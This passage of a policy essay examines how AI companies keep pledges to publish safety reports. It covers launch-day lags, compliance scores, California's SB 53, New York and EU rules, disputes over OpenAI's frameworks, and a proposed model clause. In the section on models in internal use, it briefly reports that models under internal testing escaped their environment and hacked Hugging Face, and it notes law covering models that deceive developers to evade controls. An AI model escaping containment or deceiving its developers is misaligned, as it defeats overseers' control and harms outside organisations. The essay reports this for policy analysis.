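Using the first version avoids penalising companies for updating their reports, but that version may contain mistakes. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 lists corrections to results on hacking, self-harm and honesty made five days after publication. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within two days, though the card describes several of the changes as minor. A scorer should use the first version to calculate the lag and record later changes separately.

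### When a card is too thin

The lags in the table don't distinguish a six-page card from a 200-page one. The simplest way to do that is to count pages. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, records that the updated Gemini 2.5 Pro card had 17 pages, with about two on safety evaluations, eight on the most severe risks and half a page on testing by outsiders. Another company's technical report had 22 pages but nothing on safety evaluations.

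Page counts are easy to check, but a company can fill pages without explaining much. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes a more demanding standard, under which an outside reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the company's safeguards and the remaining risk. This standard is closer to a report's purpose, but readers would probably disagree more often about whether a report met it than about how long the report was.

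A stricter standard for what counts as a report would lower the same-day share. Fortune compared Meta's card for Llama 4 with Google's thin first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and excluding Llama 4's card alone would reduce the share to 58 percent. Google's lag for Gemini 2.5 Pro would rise to 34 days if measured to the date Google published detailed results on dangerous capabilities.

Later cards also vary. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it contains more essential information than earlier cards, and Google published a separate report that month on the model's most severe risks. xAI described the "primary purpose" of its Grok 4.5 card as detailing the model's capabilities, meaning its strengths and limitations. Such a card can fulfil part of a reporting pledge, but a scorer would need to find safety results in it before calling it a safety report.

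### Sixteen companies, thirty questions

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to score companies against their pledges, and they avoided many of these problems by not measuring time. They scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on an excerpt from the commitments, using evidence available by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed 75.6 percent of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

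The researchers accepted only information that companies had published about themselves, and excluded leaks and press reports. They began with documents such as model cards and policies, then used an AI search tool to find more. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate evidence.

The average score was 53.3 percent, though Wang and colleagues give 52 percent in the abstract of the published version. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7, and Apple came last with 13.3. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 44.6 for those that signed in September. The researchers suggest that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better.

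| Commitment | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92.2 |
| Public reporting | 64 |
| Research on risks to society | 55 |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53 |
| Red-teaming | 35 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34.4 |
| Security of model weights | 22.9 |

The highest score, for marking audio and image content, is partly an artefact, because companies whose flagship models produce neither got full credit for a commitment that didn't apply to them. The eight companies whose flagship models do produce such content averaged 83.9 percent.

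A similar rule probably explains a contradiction in the lowest average score, which is for protecting model weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their abstract but 22.9 percent in their results. In the detailed scores, Palantir gets 100 percent because, as far as the researchers knew, it doesn't develop frontier models. If Palantir gets zero instead, the average falls to 16.7 percent. The introduction also lists Palantir among 11 companies with a score of zero, so the researchers may have changed its score without correcting the rest of the paper.

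Public reporting came second, but the average of 64 percent hides a large difference between the seven questions.

| What the company reported | Companies out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Effects on society, such as bias | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

The most common failures concerned the parts of a report that matter most for safety. Every company described what its model could do, which also helps to market it. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for safety evaluations, which had to cover severe risks such as chemical weapons or child safety, not just offensive language and bias. Amazon did not get the point for adversarial testing because it described its methods but not the results.

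### What a flagship-only score misses

When a question concerned a particular model, Wang and colleagues scored only the company's flagship, meaning the model they judged most prominent or capable. This kept the work manageable, but it meant they couldn't detect a missing report on a lesser release. GPT-4.1 came out after their cutoff date, but it wouldn't have lost the company any points even if it had come out earlier, because the researchers had chosen o1 as OpenAI's flagship.

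The researchers also couldn't detect delays. OpenAI took 87 days to publish its card for GPT-4o in 2024, within the period they covered, but this didn't affect OpenAI's score. Their choice of flagship was debatable in some cases. They listed Gemini 1.0 for Google, although Google had already released Gemini 1.5, and they listed Phi-4, a small model, for Microsoft.

The table of 19 releases illustrates how much a flagship-only method can miss. Someone scoring only the newest model listed for each of the five companies at the end of 2025 would have found that all five (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 and Grok 4.1) had a report on launch day. Across all 14 releases listed up to then, the same-day share was 64 percent. The flagship-only method would have left out GPT-4.1 because it was never a flagship, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 because newer models had replaced them.

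Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitments may also cover other models. Their scores are a reasonable guide to what companies disclosed about their main models at the end of 2024, but a high score isn't evidence that a company reported on every release the commitments covered, or that it reported on time.

They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They want commitments to fit each company's role, so that a firm that doesn't develop models isn't asked to protect model weights. They also recommend letting the public verify what companies do, for instance by requiring a progress report six months after signing. They praise a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments alongside the steps it has taken, though they don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic has met them. For the reporting pledges, the most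 useful page of this kind would list every release, including minor ones, with the dates of first access and of the safety report.

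## Replacing the adjective with a threshold: laws and better-drafted pledges

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required developers of the largest AI models to publish a report on each new model by the day of its release. The law defines "frontier" by a numerical threshold instead of by comparison with other companies' models.

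### California's trigger

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model, and a new one by the time it deploys a "substantially modified" version.

The count covers the original training run and everything the developer adds later, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, and then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to teach it to reason, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the improved model is a frontier model. The statute has no rule for counting the compute behind a small model trained to imitate a large one. If the large model's compute doesn't count, a company could keep a very capable small model under the threshold.

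SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition doesn't mention price, the number of users or whether the release is finished, so calling a release "experimental" or limiting it to $200-a-month subscribers wouldn't postpone the report. Unlike the White House pledge, it also seems to cover access for selected customers. Google was therefore probably deploying Gemini 4 Carbon in this sense when it gave the model to chosen cybersecurity experts on 28 October 2026, 13 days before the public could use it.

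The one exception is giving a model to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it, which doesn't count as deployment. This protects outside safety testing, but a company could try to stretch it to cover a trial release to the public.

The required contents are narrower than those in the White House pledge. Every frontier developer must publish seven basic items, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but none of the seven is a safety result. A developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage,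 in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks carried out without human oversight, or a model evading control. A large developer could therefore comply without reporting on bias or ordinary jailbreaks.

Only these large developers face penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them in court. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to publish the basic report, but the statute sets no fine for failing to do so.

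### Models in internal use

A company that keeps a frontier model for its own staff doesn't have to publish a report on it. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

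In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the hack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The other covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to extend it to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential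 information.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack in November. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies.

### New York and the European Union

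New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, as introduced by the New York State Senate (2026), copies California's compute threshold, revenue threshold, definition of deployment and list of report contents almost word for word. New York also adds an office within its financial regulator that can write detailed rules, possibly including further publication requirements. That office could presumably set a single definition of "substantially modified" for all developers.

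Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Its law also requires annual outside audits, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The audits address a weakness that ARI's advocacy paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had pointed out in California's law, whose enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

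The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk, and a company whose model exceeds that number can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way for companies to comply. Those that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI and Google did, agree to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each systemic-risk model, normally before putting it on the European market. They promise to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The trigger for the full report is clear, but outsiders can't easily check the judgment about how far a public summary is necessary.

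| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force, with a transition period for older models |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, adjustable for individual models |
| Modified models | New report if "substantially modified" | Same | Updated report if changes undermine the earlier risk assessment |
| Who gets the report | The public | The public | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
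| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe. A $1 million fine in California would be 0.005 percent of its revenue, so the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably matter more to the company than the fine.

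The American laws don't specify which changes make a modification substantial. Large developers still decide that themselves, as they do with "significant" in the White House pledge. But they must explain in their published frameworks, in advance, how they decide, and they can be fined for not following that method.

### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro under these laws

None of these duties applied when OpenAI and Google released the two disputed models in spring 2025. If SB 53 had been in force, both companies would have been well above its revenue threshold, and the labels they relied on wouldn't have helped them. OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 to developers for use in their own software, which counts as deployment. The existence of stronger models wouldn't have mattered either, because SB 53's requirements don't depend on how a model compares with others.

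Google could have claimed the exception for evaluation, since it had described the experimental rollout as a way to collect feedback. But it opened the model to every Gemini app user within four days, so it would have struggled to persuade a court that evaluation was the primary purpose.

Whether either company would have owed a report therefore depends on training compute, which neither has disclosed. Outsiders often estimate compute as six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and one with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁶. OpenAI hasn't published either number for GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't tell which side of the threshold it was on. Its price suggests it was much smaller than GPT-4.5,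 so it may well have been below the threshold, but price is a poor guide to training compute.

Even specialists can misjudge how close models are to the threshold. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train the original GPT-4, finished in 2022, which is a fifth of the threshold. Yet Brookings, a Washington think tank, wrote in an explainer on SB 53 that no current model met the threshold, which it placed several orders of magnitude above the current generation.

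SB 53 doesn't require companies to include training compute in their reports, so the public can't tell whether a company that publishes nothing is breaking the law or has a model below the threshold. The attorney general can demand the number, but someone has to suspect a violation first. Each year, beginning by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and it must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

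The answer for Gemini 2.5 Pro is more certain under the lower European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The model very likely exceeded it, since it was a leading company's best model two years after GPT-4. GPT-4.1 probably did too. The companies would then have owed the AI Office a full report on each model, but the public might have got only a summary. Even below the threshold, the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations, which GPT-4.1's customers lacked. As adopted, though, the Act gives companies until August 2027 to bring models already on the market by August 2025 into compliance.

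Even if SB 53 had covered both models, their reports could have been thin. A large developer has to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its own framework. OpenAI could have said that GPT-4.1 had no plausible chance of reaching its framework's thresholds and so needed no assessment, and Google could have relied on its Gemini 2.0 results.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The model had a system card, but the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not complied with its own framework, as the law requires of large developers.

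OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as the company's first launch treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level but applied the associated safeguards anyway. According to the Midas Project, the High rating also required specific safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model might pursue goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before release.

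Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the Midas Project had misread it. OpenAI pointed to a clarification in the system card that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

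The phrase "in conjunction with" was therefore in the report on the model, not in the framework the report was supposed to follow. It adds a condition, so it can only reduce the number of models that need the safeguards. It may accurately describe what OpenAI had always meant, but a company that explains an unclear rule in the same document that announces a release can choose the explanation with that release in mind. SB 53 allows developers to change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI presented its statement as a clarification, so it presumably didn't think this procedure applied.

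The added condition was also hard to check. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it placed long-range autonomy among its research categories, for which it was still developing threat models and advanced tests, rather than among the tracked categories, which had formal thresholds. Readers of the system card had no agreed score for judging whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough to meet the condition.

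California doesn't appear to have announced any decision on the accusation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. The new allegations concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) had published in May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and assign a risk tier from one to three in each. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers.

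This accusation is easier to assess, because anyone can search a system card for a tier. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, it should have summarised them, since SB 53 requires it to publish the results of assessments made under the framework. If it didn't, it seems to have broken its promise to assign them. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied and that the new framework explains how its existing practices match legal requirements. It might argue that the results it published under its older Preparedness Framework were enough, but according to the Midas Project they didn't include an assessment of loss of control.

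### What each way of drafting costs

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a company can work out the number before it finishes training. The Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, praises SB 53's thresholds for creating a clear and narrow scope, but thinks the definition of "frontier" could still be improved. The main drawbacks are that outsiders can't check the number and that the threshold goes out of date. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that needed 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would need 2 × 10²⁵ in 2029, so a company could release an equally capable model below the threshold with no report. The legislature accepted this risk to avoid burdening smaller companies, and noted in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

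A capability test is closer to what people care about, but the company learns the result only after training, and small choices about testing and scoring can change it. Suppose a pledge had covered every model that scored above 53 percent on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4.1 would have been in scope with the score OpenAI reported, but out of scope if the problems OpenAI left out had counted as failures. A drafter can specify the version of the test and the scoring rules, but developers may then train towards the test, and within a year or two routine models may exceed the threshold.

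Covering every publicly offered model removes nearly all of these arguments, since anyone can see whether a model is on sale. It also creates more paperwork, especially for updates. In one year, a hypothetical company releases four major models and eight smaller ones, and updates existing models 28 times. For this company, a full report takes 400 hours of staff time, a short report takes 20 hours, and a public log entry takes one.

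| Rule | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Full report for major models only | 1,600 |
| Full report for major models, short report for smaller ones | 1,760 |
| The same, plus a log entry for each update | 1,788 |
| Full report for every new model | 4,800 |
| Full report for every new model and every update | 16,000 |

With these figures, requiring a full report for every release costs ten times as much as requiring one only for major models. Adding short reports and a log to the major-model threshold raises its cost by less than 12 percent. Real companies will have different numbers, and the gap would shrink if even a short report required expensive new tests. Requiring full reports on updates could also make people less safe. If a company has to finish a report before it can release a fix for a new jailbreak, its users stay exposed until the report is done.

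Requiring short reports for all models and full reports for some would have suited GPT-4.1, which arguably needed a shorter report than a flagship model. Companies would still argue about which models need a full report, but every model would have at least a short one. OpenAI has shown that the idea is practical by covering GPT-5's small models mostly in an appendix. SB 53 also has two levels, but they depend on the developer's revenue instead of the model, and the lower one requires no safety results.

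The last option is to let a company exempt a model if it publishes its reasons. This takes almost no effort and gives others a claim they can test. OpenAI did give its reason for not publishing a card for GPT-4.1, but only in answers to journalists. If the pledge had required OpenAI to publish the reason at launch and name the models it was using for comparison, critics wouldn't have had to infer how it was reading the White House pledge. The company would still decide, though, and it could reuse the same vague paragraph every time, so the reasons need to include numbers.

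### A model clause

The clause below combines the last two options. It needs no revenue threshold because it is written for a voluntary pledge by named companies. It also specifies what evidence would show that a company had met the commitment, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

> 1. The company will publish a full safety report on each new AI model by the time anyone outside the company can first use it. This applies whatever the company calls the release, whatever it charges, however few people have access, and whether they use the model directly or through a product. Access given only to test the model for the company does not count.
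>
> 2. A full report will give the date of first access, the model's capabilities and limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, effects on fairness and bias, and the methods and results of tests for dangerous capabilities and resistance to misuse. One document may cover several models if it gives results for each.
>
> 3. The company may publish a short report instead if it names an earlier model that has a full report and shows that, on the tests in that report, the new model scores no more than five percentage points higher on any dangerous capability and no more than five points worse on any other safety test. The short report will contain these results, the date of first access and any new limitations.
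>
> 4. When the company changes a model already in use, it will record the change in a public log the same day and say which tests it repeated. It will repeat all the tests at least every six months. If the results are outside the limits in paragraph 3, it will publish a new full report within 30 days.
>
> 5. The company may withhold a result if publishing it would increase the risk of serious harm or reveal a trade secret. It will say what kind of result it has withheld and why, and publish the rest of the report.

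This clause would have required Google to report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It probably couldn't have used the short form, because the model's hacking ability had improved enough to reach an alert threshold.

OpenAI would have owed a report on GPT-4.1 on 14 April, probably a full one, because the model scored 14 percentage points below GPT-4o on StrongReject, the test using jailbreaks from academic research. OpenAI published the two scores three months apart and may have changed the test in between, so paragraph 3 would have required it to test both models the same way. If the drop had then disappeared, a short report might have been enough.

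For Gemini 4 Carbon, the date would have been 28 October 2026, when cybersecurity experts began using the model for their own work. Google could have left out details that would help attackers, but it would have had to say it was doing so.

The five-point limit is somewhat arbitrary, and it works only with large tests. On a test of 100 questions where a model gets about half right, chance typically moves the score by about five points, and the difference between two models by about seven. With 1,000 questions, the typical difference due to chance falls to about two points. The limit also fails when the earlier model's score is already close to 100 percent, because no model can beat a score of 97 percent by more than three points. Companies would have to replace such tests, and they would need the earlier model's results on the new ones.

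The clause doesn't cover a model that only the company's staff use. A public promise about such models would be hard to enforce, since outsiders might never learn that the models existed. California's confidential summaries are a better starting point, but they cover only the risk assessments a company chooses to make under its own framework. A stronger rule would require an assessment before staff begin using a model widely, and would let the state send its own experts to check it.

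## Testing whether the vague word decides how well the pledge is kept

OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" and published no system card for it, which suggests that vague scope qualifiers may decide whether companies report on their models. Other releases can test this. A release has "cover" if the company could plausibly argue that "significant" or "frontier" excludes it. If the qualifiers decide, reports should often be missing for releases with cover and should appear on time for releases without it.

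Some companies have reported on models they could have excluded, and some have failed to report on models they couldn't exclude. If either happened often, it would cast doubt on the claim that the vague word decides how well a pledge is kept.

### Companies that signed the same words

Seven companies signed the July 2023 version of the White House commitments, so the wording alone can't explain differences between them. Wang and colleagues scored each company on seven questions about what it had publicly reported by the end of 2024. Anthropic got all seven points, Amazon and Google got six each, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI got five each, and Inflection AI got three. OpenAI lost its two points for not adequately reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses. Neither failure is related to which models count as frontier.

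The eight companies that joined in September 2023 signed a definition that leaves less room to avoid reporting, because it compares a new model with the company's own best model rather than a rival's. If the qualifier determined how well companies kept the pledge, these companies should have reported more. Instead, they averaged 61 percent on the same seven questions, compared with 76 percent for the July group. The version a company signed accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation in the 15 scores. Even that figure probably overstates the wording's effect, since the two groups also have different businesses.

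Because these scores cover only flagship models, the releases examined earlier are a better test. Up to the end of 2025, Anthropic and Meta had a report on launch day for all four of their listed releases, while OpenAI and Google did for only four of their eight.

Identical wording can still give some companies a better excuse not to report. Under the moving reading, a company whose models trail the leader's never owes a report. Meta's record is therefore harder to square with the claim that the vague word decides how well the pledge is kept. Meta released Llama 4 only 11 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro and could have argued that a stronger model was already available, yet it published a thin card the day Llama 4 came out. Anthropic also published a full card for Claude Sonnet 5, which it said didn't advance its capability frontier, but this seems weaker evidence because California law may have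 required a report by then, in 2026.

### One label with opposite results

Within seven weeks, OpenAI said that neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4.1 was a frontier model, but it published a system card only for GPT-4.5. The company and its pledges were the same in both cases, so calling a model "not frontier" can't have been enough by itself to stop OpenAI from reporting.

In February, OpenAI may not yet have thought of using the label as a reason not to publish. If so, something besides the label changed between February and April. The two models also differed in prominence. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model and had a livestreamed launch, while GPT-4.1 was at first available only to developers.

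The size of the audience doesn't seem to have decided whether OpenAI published a card, though. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May, OpenAI repeated that it wasn't a frontier model, according to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, a digest of a TechCrunch article. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model's safety considerations were substantial but different from those of frontier models. The company published some test results on its new safety hub but still didn't publish a card.

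GPT-4.1 fits the claim, but one such case is weak evidence. Of the 14 releases listed up to the end of 2025, five had no report on launch day. If the label made no difference and OpenAI had attached it to two of the 14 at random, there would still have been a 60 percent chance that at least one of the two lacked a launch-day report.

### Late reports without cover

Google did not argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was behind the frontier, which would have been hard to defend. Instead, it called the release experimental and published the first model card 22 days later. Google may still have benefited from vague wording, since "public release" is also undefined. But if any undefined term can excuse a missing report, nearly every release has an excuse, and reports should be missing much more often than they are.

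Grok 4 is a problem even for this wider version of the claim, because xAI had signed only the Seoul commitments and couldn't use "significant", "frontier" or "public release" as an excuse. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details. xAI published a model card six weeks after launch and gave no known reason for the delay.

xAI also had trouble keeping a promise it had written itself. In August 2025 it published a new safety policy, and soon afterwards it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in violation of the policy's terms, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. This suggests that the company's reporting problems had more to do with its internal practices than with how governments had worded a pledge.

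| Release | Did "significant" or "frontier" give cover? | Report on launch day? | Fits the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes, under the moving reading | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | No | No |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes, under the moving reading | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | No | No | No |

Many undisputed releases, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are only weak evidence for the claim. They were flagship models with reports on launch day, which fits the claim, but almost any other explanation fits equally well because companies have their own reasons to document their most important products.

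### Before and after January 2026

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, replaced the vague word with a compute threshold and added a deadline, which allows a rough before-and-after test. If the wording had been the main obstacle, more reports should have appeared on time after the law took effect in January 2026.

Before that date, 9 of the 14 listed releases (64 percent) had a report on launch day. The earlier list has five releases from 2026, and two can be added from xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI that summer after SpaceX acquired it. The company launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Model Drop*, a newsletter post, reported no model card at launch, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days later. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) dates the next model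 to 12 August, and SpaceXAI had a card for it by the following day.

Three of these seven releases had a report on launch day and Grok 4.5 did not. The other three are uncertain, because Google may have published cards for its two newest models without listing them, and the Grok 4.6 card may have come out on either of two days. The share of 2026 releases with a launch-day report is therefore between 43 and 86 percent, so reporting could have become slower or much faster.

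xAI's own record is no clearer. Its lags were 42 days for Grok 4 and zero for Grok 4.1 before the law took effect, then six days for Grok 4.5 and at most one for Grok 4.6. The average fell, but the only certain launch-day card came before the law applied.

It's unclear whether the release of Grok 4.5 breached SB 53. SpaceXAI hasn't published enough to show whether the model was above the law's compute threshold, and it may have published the required basic information somewhere other than in the model card.

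The starting date is also debatable. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and companies may have begun to prepare before it took effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had already started to apply in August 2025. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were both released in November 2025 with cards published on launch day, could therefore belong on either side of the comparison.

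The subject of the disputes did change. The Midas Project's 2026 complaints against OpenAI concerned models that had system cards, and the question was whether OpenAI had followed its own safety frameworks. Vague wording still mattered in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where OpenAI called the relevant passage ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disagreed, writing that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". So a law can settle which models need a report and still let companies write the rules their reports must follow.

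California still has to decide which companies should be covered, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice.

A legal requirement doesn't guarantee publication either. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, reports a preliminary count of 39 published summaries and about 20 models without one when enforcement began. If each summary covers one model, about a third were missing. AIAL looked at many more developers than the few compared here, so its figure doesn't predict how OpenAI or Google would behave.

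### A concrete promise with a low score

Companies scored an average of only 34.4 percent on the White House commitment to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in AI systems, through bug bounties or similar schemes, compared with 64 percent on public reporting. If vague wording explained poor compliance, they should have done better on the commitment to offer rewards, which is concrete and easy to check. Wang and colleagues also thought companies would have natural reasons to advertise such rewards.

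The comparison weakens the claim less than it seems to. The promise to set up new bounties applies only to "systems within scope", the same qualifier as in the reporting promise. The White House text also lets a company either set up a new scheme or add AI systems to an existing one, but the researchers scored these as separate questions. Only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did both, but if either is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise. By contrast, only Anthropic got full marks for public reporting.

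Vague commitments can also score higher because they are easier to satisfy. For the vaguest ones, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. We therefore can't infer from a ranking of commitments by score whether companies take precise commitments more seriously.

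### Haste, deadlines, penalties and the press

Competition gives companies a reason to release a model before its report is ready. Grok 4.5 came out on the same day as a new ChatGPT model (Washington Examiner, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.5 on same day OpenAI rolled out new model*), and Grok 4.6 followed only five weeks later. Haste is a plausible explanation for reports that are a few days or weeks late. It explains GPT-4.1 less well, because OpenAI said that model wouldn't get a card at all. Still, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a card two days after GPT-4.1, and it may have preferred to spend its safety staff's time on those models.

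The missing deadline fits the evidence better. None of the pledges required a report by launch day, and four of the 14 releases up to the end of 2025 had late reports. Most of the others still had a report on launch day, so the missing deadline allows delays but doesn't explain why a particular company delays.

Before 2026, no company that had signed the pledge faced a penalty for breaking it, so the lack of a penalty can't explain differences between releases, such as why OpenAI reported on GPT-4.5 but not on GPT-4.1. It may explain why OpenAI risked little with either choice, and why the overall record wasn't better.

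Press attention probably had some effect. OpenAI added a note on safety testing to its Deep Research page the day after launch. Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro card soon after telling Fortune that a report was coming, and xAI's Grok 4 card is dated 34 days after Fortune reported that the model had none. It is hard to know whether the coverage caused any of this, since journalists are much more likely to write about a missing report than one published on time.

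GPT-4.1 got plenty of coverage too. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) appeared the day after release, but OpenAI never published a card. The word "frontier" may have made a difference. Google's excuse was based on the stage of the release, so Google could not keep using it once the model was generally available, and eventually had to publish a report or find another excuse. OpenAI's excuse was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and it could keep giving that answer because the passage of time would not make the model any more of one. If so, the qualifier helps explain why a report never appeared, rather than why it was late, but the evidence is a single model.

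### Evidence from food advertising and human rights courts

Food companies have much more experience with voluntary pledges than AI companies do. In 2006, American companies began promising through the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative to advertise only healthier products to children. The pledge covers "child-directed" television programmes, originally defined as those whose audience is at least 35 percent children. The threshold later fell to 30 percent.

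Powell, Leider and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Children’s Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television*, used ratings from an average of 41,000 households to estimate how many food advertisements children saw in each of five years between 2013 and 2022. They used the 35 percent threshold to identify children's programmes. The results below are for children aged two to five. The figures for other programmes are the total minus those for children's programmes.

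| Advertisements seen per child per year | 2013 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member companies, children's programmes | 1,238 | 24 | −98% |
| Member companies, other programmes | 1,489 | 412 | −72% |
| Other companies, children's programmes | 465 | 59 | −87% |

Member companies almost stopped advertising on the programmes their pledge covered. But by 2022, about 94 percent of their advertisements that these children saw were on other programmes. So companies can closely follow a pledge with a clear numerical scope even when that scope leaves out most of what people were worried about.

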